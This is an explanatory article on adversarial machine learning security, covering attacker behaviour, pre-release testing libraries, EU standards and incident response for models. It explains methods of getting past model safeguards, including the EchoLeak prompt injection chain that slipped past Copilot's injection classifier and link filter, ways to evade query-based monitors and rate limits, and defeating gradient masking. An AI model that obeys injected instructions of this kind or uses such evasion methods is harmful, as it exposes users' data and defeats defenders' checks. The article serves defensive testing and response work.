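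People who had encountered a circumvention tended to have more safeguards in place. They may have added the safeguards afterwards, or people with more safeguards may notice more attacks.

When asked about their biggest security challenge, before the survey had named any attacks, seven participants mentioned poisoning and three mentioned evasion, the use of adversarial examples against a running model. Poisoning also ranked above evasion in the Microsoft study, even though most research is on evasion. Participants who thought evasion was irrelevant to them mostly gave practical reasons. Eleven said an attacker couldn't access their model's input data, ten said the attack didn't fit how they used the model, and seven doubted anyone would want to try. The first reason may well be sound for a model that processes only a company's own records, but it is a bad reason for a spam filter, which has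 to process messages from strangers.

### Do attackers search for the worst case?

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) argues that attackers use the easiest method that works, which is rarely the kind of attack researchers study. The team, which included people from Meta and from the research group of the security company Norton, first looked at the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and failures involving AI. They found no incident caused by adversarial examples or the use of gradients.

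That is weak evidence on its own. The database can't contain attacks that nobody noticed, and a report of a successful fraud may not reveal how the fraudster found an input that worked.

Apruzzese and colleagues have better evidence from a running system. A security company gave them data from its phishing detector, which uses deep learning to recognize fraudulent websites. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages, which experts then had to check by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small part of the rest and found tricks that have been around for decades. They also released screenshots of 100 "evasive" pages.

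This is good evidence that simple tricks are common and still work. It is much weaker evidence about sophisticated attacks, because the sample contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. If an attacker had adjusted a page until the detector classified it as harmless with high confidence, the experts would never have seen it.

The team also analyzed a 2021 contest in which participants had to get phishing pages past a detector without seeing how it worked, using as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners were the last to submit a solution and the third-placed team was the first, so the number of queries is a poor measure of the human time an attack takes. The rules probably favoured expertise over computation, though, since an attacker with a private copy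 of a detector could run as many queries as they liked.

Deployed systems also tend to be more than a single model. At Facebook, spam must pass through several layers of defense, each combining machine learning with other methods. The first layers are meant to block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries, and few events reach the bottom layer, where deep learning is most useful. The final decision draws on several layers and is delayed, so a spammer gets little of the feedback that a search algorithm needs.

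Research papers rarely deal with any of this. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 78 considered only deep learning, three gave a cost in money, and none counted the attacker's effort. They recommend that researchers count it, and they see value in defenses that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, since most real attackers have limited knowledge. But they say they cannot yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients.

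*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) has since repeated the claim, calling gradient attacks impractical against network intrusion detection systems. It argues that outsiders can't see or query the model, and that the features the model uses are so closely linked that an attacker can't change them freely. These arguments are reasonable, but the paper relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of real cases, so it adds no new evidence about what attackers do. The claim also supports the paper's own proposal, which is to do without a resource-intensive defense.

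An attacker can run much the same search without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes how an attacker could try random changes, keep the best one and repeat from there. The gradient mainly saves time by showing which changes matter most. The users who tested comments on a spam filter were doing a slow version of this search by hand. So even if real attackers don't compute gradients, they may still look for a model's worst inputs.

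Probably more important, Gilmer and colleagues argued that real attackers have no reason to stay within a perturbation budget. If they did, guesswork would be unlikely to defeat a model that had withstood a thorough gradient search. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) makes the related point that it is unclear how the usual threat model applies to deployed systems at all.

### Why the threat may be growing

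Criminals do attack machine learning systems. Mink and colleagues cite attackers who got past the facial recognition of Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, to impersonate victims, and others who poisoned VirusTotal's malware detection so that it flagged harmless files. An interviewee who worked in cybersecurity told Bieringer and colleagues about seeing plenty of deliberate circumvention by "common criminals" committing semi-automated fraud. The interviewee added that these criminals had probably never heard of adversarial machine learning, and that a systematic, scientific approach to crime hadn't really appeared yet.

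These cases show that attackers can profit from fooling a model, but there are too few cases to show whether such attacks are becoming more common. The argument that the threat is growing rests on what attackers could now do and what it would cost them.

The May 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues is the best evidence of what attackers could do. The researchers attacked six commercial models that read images, with success rates between 22% and 100% in their main experiments. They had no access to the models' inner workings, so they ran ordinary PGD on freely available image models, and the altered pictures often fooled the commercial ones too. Keeping a model's parameters secret therefore doesn't prevent gradient attacks. The attacks were better at hiding something than at replacing it with something specific. Four models failed to recognize the public figure in an altered picture 84% to 96%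 of the time, but named the person the researchers had chosen in only 22% to 54% of cases.

This was a demonstration by researchers, who picked suitable pictures by hand, and it doesn't show that anyone else is doing the same. Zhang and colleagues say that adversarial examples have mostly remained a theoretical curiosity, and that cruder methods often work. They still argue that their success rates are a lower bound, because a real attacker could test in private first, as with prompt injection.

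Their result can be reconciled with the argument that attackers prefer low-effort methods. Attackers use crude tricks when those work, but crude tricks fail when the change has to go unnoticed, and a gradient attack may then be the easiest option left. AI agents like those tested on AutoAdvExBench may also make gradient attacks easier to carry out.

The lack of reported cases is stronger evidence that attacks are rare for some kinds of attack than for others. Someone who loses money to an impersonator will usually complain, so fraud tends to come to light even if nobody works out how the attacker fooled the model. But when a chatbot confidently misdescribes a doctored photograph, the user has no reason to complain, and the company that runs the chatbot sees an ordinary question and answer.

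## What developers can and cannot test before release

A company may never hear about a successful attack on its model, so it has to find weaknesses before release. Developers of ordinary software have a routine for this. In 2001 the Code Red worm exploited a one-line error in Microsoft's web server. The next year Microsoft stopped developing new software for two months to fix known security bugs, and the resulting practices became the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL). According to the 2020 interview study *Adversarial Machine Learning*, reported vulnerabilities fell by 45% between Windows XP and Windows Vista and by 91% between SQL Server 2000 and SQL Server 2005. Other things also changed between those versions, so the SDL may not account for the entire drop.

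The Microsoft researchers went through the SDL and asked what machine learning developers lacked by comparison. Six of the gaps concern work before release:

| Need | Ordinary software | Machine learning in 2020 | Machine learning in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared catalog of attacks | MITRE ATT&CK | Scattered research papers | MITRE ATLAS and NIST AI 100-2 |
| Secure coding guidance | Rules for Python, Java, C and C++ | Sparse, with some from TensorFlow | Useful for the code around a model, not for the model's decisions |
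| Static and dynamic analysis | Tools that check code with and without running it | Attack libraries, almost no static analysis | More attack libraries, and verifiers for small networks |
| Automated tests in the build pipeline | Security checks at every build | A proposal | Scanners, mainly for language models |
| Red teaming | Independent teams, required for some government sales | Facebook's new team | Established at several AI companies, with tools that automate part of it |
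| Outside inspection | Centers where customers can examine source code | A proposal | Outside tests of some models |

### Catalogs of attacks

MITRE, an American non-profit research organization, runs ATT&CK, a searchable catalog of the methods hackers use. Each entry describes a method, the groups known to use it and ways to detect it. The 2020 study recommended that researchers add attacks on machine learning to ATT&CK, so that security analysts could find them in one place.

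MITRE lists attacks on machine learning systems in ATLAS, a companion to its ATT&CK catalog of cyberattacks. ATLAS was originally called the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. By 2021, Microsoft was automating techniques from the matrix and running them against its own AI services, according to Help Net Security's *Counterfit*. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks, NIST AI 100-2, last revised in 2025. It separates attacks on predictive AI, such as image classifiers, from attacks on generative AI, such as chatbots.

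Organizations have met this need best, although analysts now have several sources to check. A 2026 survey by Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, also titled *Adversarial Machine Learning*, relates research findings to ATLAS, a top-ten list from the security group OWASP, NIST's risk framework, an international management standard and the EU AI Act.

A catalog of attacks helps a team decide what to test, but it includes only attacks that somebody has reported, and it can't show whether a model will withstand them.

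### Checking code and checking a model

A static analysis tool looks for errors in a program without running it. The tool maps the possible paths through the source code, then searches the map for patterns that break a rule. This works well for the software around a model, including the software that tests the model.

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a widely used attack library, has a flaw of this kind. One of its components loads a model's weights from a file without turning on a protective setting, so the file can carry a hidden program. According to releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox*, the flaw affects versions up to 1.20.1 and has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. A rule to always load weights with this setting on could prevent the flaw, and a static analyzer could enforce that rule. ART's developers apparently use a static analyzer, since the project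 page has a badge for CodeQL, but they still released versions with this flaw.

Developers have no rule for finding a network's vulnerability to adversarial examples by inspecting its code, because the code that runs a robust network can be identical to the code that runs a fragile one. A network's decisions come from millions of learned numbers, and the flaw can't be traced to any single one. The 2020 study expressed the hope that tools for mapping machine learning code would lead to static analysis. The closest method today is formal verification, which is still difficult to apply even to small transformers.

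A more modest suggestion in the same study was to sort coding guidance by how much damage a mistake could do. An outdated random-number function is unacceptable for generating cryptographic secrets but fine for numbering the processes in an operating system. Applying this to models would mean requiring more evidence of robustness for one that approves payments than for one that sorts holiday photos. This seems sensible, but it only helps developers decide where to be strict.

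Dynamic analysis runs the program and watches what happens. Attack libraries do this for models, and they are the main tool developers have.

### What the libraries take in and return

| Library | The user supplies | The library returns | Latest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART | A model, data and a choice of attack or defense | Depending on the attack, altered inputs, poisoned training data or a copy of the model | 1.20.1, July 2025 |
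| Foolbox | An image model, pictures, correct labels and a list of budgets | Altered pictures, and whether each one fooled the model at each budget | 3.3.4, over two years old in June 2026 |
| Counterfit | A target model and the name of an attack | The results of that attack | 1.1.0, code last changed in October 2023 |
| PyRIT | A generative AI system, attack techniques and a way to score answers | The exchanges and their scores | 1.1.0, September 2026 |
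| garak | The name or web address of a language model | Pass or fail and a failure rate for each test, with logs | 0.15.0, current in June 2026 |

ART has the widest coverage. LF AI & Data's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) v1.20* lists four kinds of threat: evasion, poisoning, extraction (copying a model) and inference (learning about its training data). It supports the main machine learning frameworks and works with images, tables, audio and video. ART covers model stealing and attacks on privacy, which the Microsoft researchers said in 2020 that testing tools should also cover. Version 1.20.0 added recent object detectors from the YOLO family and dropped two outdated frameworks, according to NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0*. But development has slowed. The pepy.tech page *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* shows no release after July 2025, and OpenTrain found in June 2026 that nobody had changed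 the code for six months.

Foolbox, by Rauber, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), is simpler. It has gradient-based attacks and attacks that use only the model's decisions, but Wenink points out that it has no defenses or evaluation metrics. Its developers still list PyTorch 1.10.1, released in 2021, as the version they test with, though they expect newer versions to work.

Microsoft built *Counterfit* so that security staff could run published attacks without knowing how each model works. It is a layer on top of other libraries, including ART and TextAttack, which attacks text classifiers. Its installation instructions specify Python 3.8, which the Python developers stopped supporting in 2024. In March 2025, Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source projects, listed the last code change as October 2023. Counterfit's page still showed version 1.1.0 a year later.

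Tools for language models are much more active. Microsoft released version 1.0.0 of its Python Risk Identification Tool for generative AI (PyRIT) on July 24, 2026, and version 1.1.0 six weeks later. Rubinlake's *PyRIT* lists about 80,000 downloads of the tool in the 30 days to September 30, while pepy.tech counted about 28,000 for ART in a month.

NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* has the simplest procedure. It sends a model a large set of prepared prompts, ten times each by default, and detectors check the answers. The prompts include well-known jailbreaks, instructions hidden in unusual text encodings, and requests for malware. A few tests adapt to the model's answers. In one, GPT-2, a language model from 2019, writes prompts meant to provoke toxic replies. NVIDIA describes this test as a prototype.

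Old image-attack libraries are still useful because PGD works the same way as it did in 2017. The problem is getting their code to run with new models. Old jailbreak prompts become less useful faster, since developers can train a language model to refuse the exact wording of a famous one. A popular library can also contain faulty attacks, such as the PGD error that Pintor and colleagues found in both ART and Foolbox.

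### One model on its way to release

Suppose an online marketplace uses an image classifier to block photographs of guns. A seller gains only if the model lets a gun through, so the team collects 1,000 gun photographs and leaves out everything else. It runs Foolbox's PGD attack with the default settings, 40 steps from one random start, and the list of budgets from the library's own example. These are made-up results for five of the budgets. Each figure is the number of photographs that the model still blocks:

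| Budget (ℓ∞) | Default PGD | Random noise | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 950 | 950 | 950 |
| 0.01 | 947 | 948 | 210 |
| 0.03 | 940 | 941 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 895 | 897 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At first the team has only the second column, and those results look excellent. At a budget of 0.03, close to the usual 8/255, the model withstands attacks on 94% of the photographs. The curve also falls to zero at the largest budget, as it should in a sound evaluation.

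In the team's test, the model still blocked 940 of 1,000 gun photographs after Foolbox's default PGD attack, which had full access to the model and a budget of 0.03. Robust accuracy on those photographs is therefore at most 94%, but the test doesn't show that the model is 94% robust or that it resists adversarial examples.

The third column shows why. When the team adds random noise of the same size, with no search, it gets almost the same figures, and a working attack should do far better than noise. This model rounds pixel values before it classifies them, which stops PGD at its random starting point. The curve still reaches zero because that starting point is pure static at a budget of 1.0. The team could easily have mistaken the zero for a sign that the attack worked.

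A specialist who recognizes the problem replaces the rounding step's gradient with a stand-in, as Athalye and colleagues did, and gets the results in the last column. The upper bound at 0.03 drops from 94% to 1%.

The attacks need little computing time. If one graphics processor can run the model and compute gradients for 200 photographs per second, the default attack takes about 23 minutes for all seven non-zero budgets in Foolbox's example. AutoAttack, at the highest number of queries that Scionis and colleagues recorded, would take about nine hours for one budget, so it could run overnight.

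The specialist's time is harder to estimate. Someone who knows the literature might find a rounding step in an hour, helped by the fact that the team already has its own code running, but an unfamiliar defense can take weeks. Papers rarely report the attacker's effort, so they give little basis for a budget. AI agents are much cheaper than a specialist, but those tested in 2025 failed on most real defenses.

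Even the adaptive attack does not include the tricks a gun seller would probably try first, such as pasting an emoji over the trigger or photographing a screen. Counterfit, though neglected, is the most useful of the five libraries for testing these, because its image attacks include about 30 ordinary edits, among them cropping, text overlays, emoji, meme borders and fake screenshots. Trying each edit once on all 1,000 photographs would take less than three minutes, although installing the tool may well take longer.

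One machine learning engineer in the 2020 interviews asked, "If system is spoofed, what is the worst possible outcome?" A team can't get the answer from any library. It has to work out for itself, for example, whether a gun photograph that gets past the model goes straight onto the site or to a human reviewer.

### Why a pass-or-fail gate suits known bugs

Software companies run automatic tests whenever a developer changes the code, and a failed test stops the release. The 2020 study called for adding attacks on models to these tests, which developers can now do for language models. For example, idvorkin's *Garak* describes using garak to run the same tests on every new version and compare the scores. Microsoft has built PyRIT into its Foundry platform, so customers can automatically attack a model or agent before it goes into production (Microsoft, 2025).

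The method works for ordinary bugs because a bug is usually in a specific part of the code. If a program crashes on file names longer than 255 characters, the developer fixes the line responsible and adds a test with a long name, which fails if the crash comes back.

An adversarial example can't be traced to one place in the model that developers can fix. Suppose the marketplace saves 500 altered photographs that got past version 1 and uses them as a test. After retraining, version 2 blocks 450 of them. Version 2 may still be just as easy to attack, because retraining has changed the model's decisions everywhere and a new attack may find just as many photographs that get through. A useful release test therefore has to run the attack again on the new version rather than reuse the saved photographs.

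Even if a team reruns the attack, a release gate can lead it to choose the wrong model. Suppose the team has two candidates and requires 60% robust accuracy under PGD. The first has a true robust accuracy of 50% and scores 52% under PGD. The second has a true robust accuracy of only 5%, but scores 80% because it masks its gradients. The team would therefore release the second model, even though it is much less robust. A team that keeps adjusting its model until it passes will tend to end up with a model whose weaknesses the attack doesn't detect.

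Randomness also makes language models hard to test. Garak marks a test as failed if even one answer is bad. Suppose a test produces 840 answers and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being bad. The same unchanged model will then pass 43% of the time. Comparing failure rates is better than counting passes, but telling rates this low apart takes many thousands of answers.

A newer model can fail more often because it is more capable, even if its developers have not become careless. In NVIDIA's example, ChatGPT was much more vulnerable than an older GPT-3 model to instructions hidden in text encodings, probably because it could read more of the encodings.

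Gates can reliably stop a release that brings back a known failure, such as an emoji trick that sellers used last month, but passing them doesn't rule out new failures.

### Red teams and outside inspectors

In ordinary security, a red team is independent of the developers and may use any method that works. The 2020 study divides the risk of an attack into its impact and its likelihood. Developers estimate the impact by listing what could go wrong, and the red team helps assess the likelihood by attempting the attack. A red team for the marketplace would open seller accounts and try to list a gun, rather than start with a perturbation budget.

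Tools can do some of this work. One is PyRIT, which began in 2022 as a set of scripts for Microsoft's own red team. Munoz and Minnich (2024) designed it to let red teamers look for new risks and jailbreaks on any model or platform. According to SecurityWeek, Microsoft says PyRIT is "not a replacement for manual red teaming" but takes over tedious tasks and points experts to likely weak spots. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), which may be the best outside check so far, tried the tool on threats to AI agents such as memory tampering, tool misuse and attacks involving several agents.

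Red teaming resembles real attacks more closely than any attack library does, but its results depend on who is on the team and how much time they have. Two companies that both report "red teaming" may therefore have done very different amounts of it.

Outside inspection has changed the least. Companies such as Kaspersky and Huawei run transparency centers, secure rooms where visitors can examine product source code. The 2020 study proposed similar centers for machine learning toolkits, cloud AI services and models inside devices such as phones.

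An inspector would learn little about a model's worst case from reading its code. They would have to attack the model, which requires access to its parameters and to every step that processes the input, as well as enough time to design an adaptive attack. RobustBench's maintainers do something similar for public image classifiers, but with a fixed test. Commercial systems are harder to inspect because companies keep some of their safeguards secret.

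### What European law requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act is the most direct legal requirement for adversarial robustness. High-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, their developers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks, including adversarial examples. The article does not specify a perturbation budget, which attacks to test against, or a minimum robust accuracy. The marketplace's gun filter is probably not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, in which case Article 15 would not apply to it.

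In 2024, the European Commission's research service, the JRC, explained that the duties would start in August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved the start to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Companies will then have to show compliance through a conformity assessment. They may carry it out themselves for most of the uses on the Act's list, so the law won't bring in many outside inspectors.

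The EU AI Act leaves the technical detail to harmonized standards. A company that follows one is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement, but only once the EU has cited the standard in its Official Journal. No standard yet provides this presumption for Article 15's requirement on adversarial examples.

The closest standard is prEN 18282, a draft from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (CEN-CENELEC, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026). It was due to reach consultation in August 2025 but got there in May 2026. The public could comment until July 15, according to the German listing (DIN, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026). CEN-CENELEC plans to publish the standard in January 2027, which would give companies about eleven months to apply it if there are no further delays.

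The draft's clause on adversarial testing covers the right topics, including how to identify relevant attacks, how to design and run the tests, and what to assume about the attacker's knowledge. The draft's stated scope also includes objective criteria for deciding whether a measure works. But the clause is at most two pages long, and the acceptance criteria for all types of security testing take up less than one. That is enough space to state principles, but hardly enough to specify which norm, budget and attacks to use for systems as different as a face scanner and a program that ranks job applications.

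According to the introduction, the measures don't guarantee protection against every attack. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, a company may use another and justify the choice in its technical documentation.

A second draft standard, prEN 18229-2, covers accuracy and robustness in general. Its first comment period closed in January 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute (ISS, 2025), and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists a newer draft with an edition date of January 2027. In August 2026 the same committee started a separate part on accuracy alone, so it hasn't even settled how to divide the subject.

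The flexibility is defensible, since any fixed test would have the weaknesses of a fixed gate, and a standard takes years to change. But it also means two companies could claim to comply after tests of very different strength. One might run a library's default attack for 23 minutes, while the other might pay a specialist for a month. Whether an assessor can tell them apart will depend on how much detail about the attacks the documentation must include.

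## What incident responders can and cannot do during an attack

Suppose the marketplace releases its gun filter, and three weeks later a customer reports a pistol for sale. An incident responder has to work out whether this is an attack, how serious it is, how to stop it, what caused it and how to prevent a repeat. Responders have standard tools for each step in ordinary software. The 2020 interview study *Adversarial Machine Learning* lists six tools they lacked for machine learning models: logging, detection, vulnerability scoring, response playbooks, forensics and patching.

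### Noticing an attack

An operating system logs important events, such as a program starting, and sends them to a central system where analysts search for anything unusual. Malware has to run to do damage, so it often leaves a record that looks out of place. But a successful attack on the gun filter leaves the same record as thousands of legitimate uploads: a photograph came in and the model labelled it harmless.

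The pistol alone is weak evidence of an attack. The filter missed 5% of unaltered gun photographs in the release tests, so if sellers who don't know the rules upload 20 such photographs a day, about one a day gets through without any attack. Ten misses from one account would be more suspicious, but they could also be ten pictures of the same oddly shaped gun. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, based on an examination of deployed systems with millions of users, also reports that defenders struggle to tell whether an input is merely new to the model or part of an attack.

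A responder can at least search the logs, if the company kept good ones. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) lists what a company should record for each request, including the time, the user, the full input and output, the model version, any documents the model retrieved and any tools it used. It also suggests recording the model's confidence, because unusually high confidence on a manipulated input could reveal an attack, but a responder can only use that clue after working out that the input was manipulated.

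For the gun filter, the log must include the exact file the seller uploaded. If the marketplace keeps only a compressed copy for display, the compression may have erased the attacker's change, so the model may label the copy correctly. Keeping the originals is expensive. With 100,000 new listings a day, each with five 3 MB photographs, 90 days of uploads take up 135 TB. The Coalition for Secure AI accepts that storage is limited and recommends deciding during system design which data to keep. Prompt logs also need privacy controls because they contain whatever users typed.

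The 2020 study proposed a practical test of such logs. Developers run the attacks that would hurt them most and check whether an analyst can trace the resulting records back to the attack. The marketplace could reuse the altered photographs from its release tests, so the test would take little extra work.

### Looking for the search

A monitor can also look for the search that produced an attack. An attacker who sees only the model's answers usually has to try many slightly different versions of one picture. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* cites a 2019 proposal by Chen and colleagues to detect and block such queries. A monitor of this kind can work as follows:

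1. Convert each uploaded picture into a short list of numbers, chosen so that similar pictures get similar lists.
2. Compare the list with those from the same account's earlier uploads.
3. Raise an alarm if the new picture is very close to many of them, say 50.

Honest sellers also upload similar pictures, such as when they photograph a sofa from several angles or list it again because it didn't sell. Suppose 100,000 accounts are active each day and ten belong to attackers. A monitor that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others raises about 509 alarms, of which fewer than 2% are real. At five minutes per alarm, checking them takes more than 42 hours a day. If the monitor blocks accounts automatically, about 500 honest sellers lose access every day. Raising the threshold for an alarm reduces false alarms but lets attackers try more variations.

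Researchers have defeated published monitors of this kind with attacks designed to evade them. An attacker can also search in private on freely available models, as Zhang and colleagues did, and upload only the finished picture, so the monitor has no series of queries to detect.

Simple limits on failed attempts have similar gaps. OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) gives an example rule that suspends a user's access key after more than 50 failed content checks from one internet address in ten minutes. An attacker who stays at 50 can still fail 7,200 times a day, and Square Attack needs at most 5,000 queries per image. The rule will stop careless attackers and slow down patient ones.

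Slowing attackers down has some value. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* reports that a team attacking its own company's systems seldom succeeded on the first attempt, even with full knowledge of the software and models. The paper therefore recommends that a system stop accepting inputs and returning answers after several suspicious inputs. The team also found that objects designed to fool a camera often worked in some video frames and failed in others, so predictions that jump from frame to frame may indicate an attack.

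Detection rules for attacks on language models have become easier to share. Analysts of ordinary cyberattacks write their rules in a common format called Sigma, so that one company's discovery can protect others, and the 2020 study called for a similar format for attacks on models. OWASP points to Nova, a tool whose rules combine keywords, similarity of meaning and a language model's judgment. OWASP also suggests storing hashes, short codes computed from malicious prompts, to recognize variations of those prompts. This requires a special kind of hash that gives similar text similar codes, because an ordinary hash changes completely when one letter changes.

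### Judging how serious it is

A flaw found in ordinary software gets an identification number in a public database, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), and a severity score of up to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The 2020 study cites CVE-2020-0674, a flaw in Internet Explorer with a score of 7.5. A responder who learns of such a flaw can check whether the company runs an affected version and whether an update exists.

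The system has also covered at least one serious attack on an AI assistant. EchoLeak, or CVE-2025-32711, was a prompt injection against Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can read a company's email and documents. Researchers at Aim Security discovered it, and OWASP describes how it worked:

1. The attacker sends an email worded as if its instructions were for the human recipient. This gets it past the classifier that looks for injected prompts.
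2. Copilot processes the email, which contains a link designed to collect sensitive data from whatever else Copilot has in front of it.
3. The link uses an unusual format that Copilot's link filter misses.
4. Quirks in SharePoint and Teams, two other Microsoft products, get around a rule that limits which sites the page may contact.

The victim doesn't have to click on anything. EchoLeak scored 9.3, and Microsoft has fixed it. According to OWASP, no customers were compromised.

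CVE suits the last two steps well. A program either filters a certain link format or doesn't, and a developer can fix the filter and test it. The first two steps depend on how a classifier and a language model respond to a particular wording. An update can make them fail less often, but another wording may still get past them. So a responder who sees that EchoLeak has a fix knows that this chain of steps no longer works, but has little evidence about whether a different malicious email would succeed.

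An adversarial weakness in an image classifier fits even less well. Adversarial examples exist for both the marketplace's fragile filter and the most robust models on RobustBench, so all of them would need a CVE entry, and none has a fixed version to install. The models differ in how often attacks succeed. CVSS rates attack difficulty in a few fixed categories, which can't capture a success rate that depends on the number of attempts.

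A score for models would have to include the success rate, the number of attempts, the attacker's access and what the system does with a wrong answer. The 2020 study left open how to combine risk and impact. It also noted that companies couldn't scan their systems for known weaknesses in models. If a company has retrained a public model on its own data, checking the version number isn't enough to tell whether the model has a known weakness, so someone has to run the attack against it.

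OWASP avoids the problem by scoring the incident instead of the weakness. A responder rates the damage from 1 to 4 in each of five areas, including the system's function and its data, and the highest rating sets the incident's severity. If data exposure rates 4 and everything else rates 1 or 2, the incident is critical. The responder can do this without knowing the model's robust accuracy, but still has to know the damage, and can't tell from one reported pistol how many others the filter has missed.

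### Containing the attack

In a ransomware attack, the responder finds the other machines connected to the infected one and disconnects them from the network. Models are harder to isolate because other software depends on their answers. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) found that models often act on the output of other models, so one wrong answer can spread through a system without any further attack. It suggested research into isolating models from one another, similar to the way antivirus software quarantines an infected file.

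OWASP therefore counts the affected decisions as part of an incident's extent, along with the affected models, data and applications. For the marketplace, this means every listing that the filter has approved since the attack began. The responder can't use the same filter to recheck them, because it would probably repeat its mistakes. People have to review a sample, starting with the suspicious account's listings.

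Several organizations have published guidance on what to do next. The AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA published in January 2025, mainly covers what companies should report to CISA and to one another. Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) offers a conceptual framework for extending a company's existing incident response. The Coalition for Secure AI and OWASP give more operational detail.

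The Coalition for Secure AI recommends different steps for different kinds of language-model system:

| System | First steps |
|---|---|
| Chatbot | Check inputs, filter content, make answers less random |
| Chatbot with memory | Reset the memory, separate user sessions, delete conversation history |
| System that looks up documents | Quarantine the source, check what the system retrieves |
| Agent | Turn off its tools, tighten its permissions |

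Turning off an agent's tools is the strongest of these measures, because it works whatever the attacker wrote. Making answers less random helps much less, and if an injected instruction has made the harmful answer the most likely one, it makes that answer even more likely. Resetting a memory can destroy evidence of how the attack worked, so the coalition recommends copying the data and the model first.

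The coalition also provides sample playbooks in a format that security software can run. The one for prompt injection scans user input, retrieved documents and the agent's configuration for known attack patterns. It suspends the session if it finds a pattern in a user's message, filters the document if the pattern is in a web document, and disables the agent if the pattern is in the configuration. It then alerts the security team and logs the incident. If the scan finds nothing, the playbook ends, so an attack with new wording triggers none of these steps.

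In the playbook for poisoned training data, a program looks for anomalies, then a person reviews the scores and confirms that poisoning is likely. The playbook doesn't include a method for finding the anomalies, which is the hardest part of the work.

The guidance is more useful on how to organize a response. In the coalition's sample plan, the incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an engineer carries it out, and the legal team is consulted first. OWASP recommends that a small company have a response team of five to seven people, some of whom also have other jobs. It also recommends that companies keep contact details for their model providers.

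OWASP's example deadlines for a critical incident are harder to meet: 15 minutes to start containment, four hours to remove the cause and eight hours to restore service. Removing the cause can mean deploying a new, verified model. For the marketplace, running AutoAttack at one budget could take about nine hours on one graphics processor, which is longer than the eight hours allowed for restoring service. More processors would shorten the test, but they wouldn't help much with retraining the model or designing an adaptive attack.

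Both guides also focus on language models. The coalition lists inputs designed to evade a filter as a type of incident, but its response plan covers only language models, systems that look up documents, and agents. A responder dealing with the gun filter would have to adapt most of the advice.

Companies can test the guidance themselves. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends discussing a simulated attack every quarter and running practical drills that measure response times. CISA's playbook grew out of such discussions. They can reveal that nobody has the authority to switch off a model, but they can't show whether a scanner would catch a new injection. Testing the scanner requires a simulated attack on the real system by someone free to change the injection's wording.

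### Finding the cause

After containing an ordinary attack, investigators try to trace it to a cause, such as the single line of code that let in the Code Red worm. In 2020, the Microsoft researchers were still asking what to examine after an attack on a model. The main records, and the difficulties with each, are now reasonably clear:

| Record | What it helps to establish | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
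| Exact input | Whether the model makes the same mistake again | Storage and privacy |
| Model version, settings and hidden instructions | Which system made the decision | A provider may change a model without notice |
| Original output | What the model returned at the time | Running the model again may give a different answer |
| Retrieved documents and tool use | Where an injection came from and what the agent did | The logs are often in several systems |
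| Training data and its sources | Whether someone tampered with the training | Companies that rent a model usually don't have it |

With the first three records, an investigator can confirm that a particular photograph fools a particular version of the gun filter. Showing that someone altered the photograph on purpose is harder, because the investigator doesn't have the original to compare it with. Automatic detectors are a poor substitute for that comparison, because attackers can adapt to them. Even if the seller admits to the attack, the investigator won't find a faulty line of code behind it, because the cause is the filter's general vulnerability to small changes.

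Poisoning leaves more evidence, because the harmful examples are in the training data. Some methods start from a wrong answer and work backwards. They divide the training data into groups, estimate whether the model would still make the mistake without each group, set aside the groups that don't matter and repeat this on the rest. This can narrow a large dataset down to the examples responsible. It requires the training data and at least one input that triggers the mistake, so it doesn't help a company that didn't keep both or hasn't noticed the attack. It also can't explain an ordinary adversarial example, which needs no poisoned data.

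If a model learns from its users, the company also needs to know which inputs went into later training. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends tracking this. Without such a record, a company can block the account that sent malicious examples but can't find the models that learned from them.

Investigators can use language models to search long logs, but those logs contain the attacker's own text. An instruction hidden in an email can mislead the investigator's model just as it misled the AI assistant that was attacked. The coalition warns about attacks on such tools and suggests running them in an isolated environment.

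In ordinary attacks, analysts try to identify the attacker by comparing the servers and tools used with those of known groups. According to the 2020 study, it was unclear how this would work for attacks on models. A login record or payment account may still identify the gun seller, but the altered photograph may show only that someone used a public attack library.

### Repairing the model

Companies such as Microsoft and Adobe release software fixes on a regular schedule. Before releasing a fix, the developer can test that the flaw is gone and that the program still works. Both tests are harder for a model, because attacks made for one model often work on another, and the new version may make mistakes that the old one didn't.

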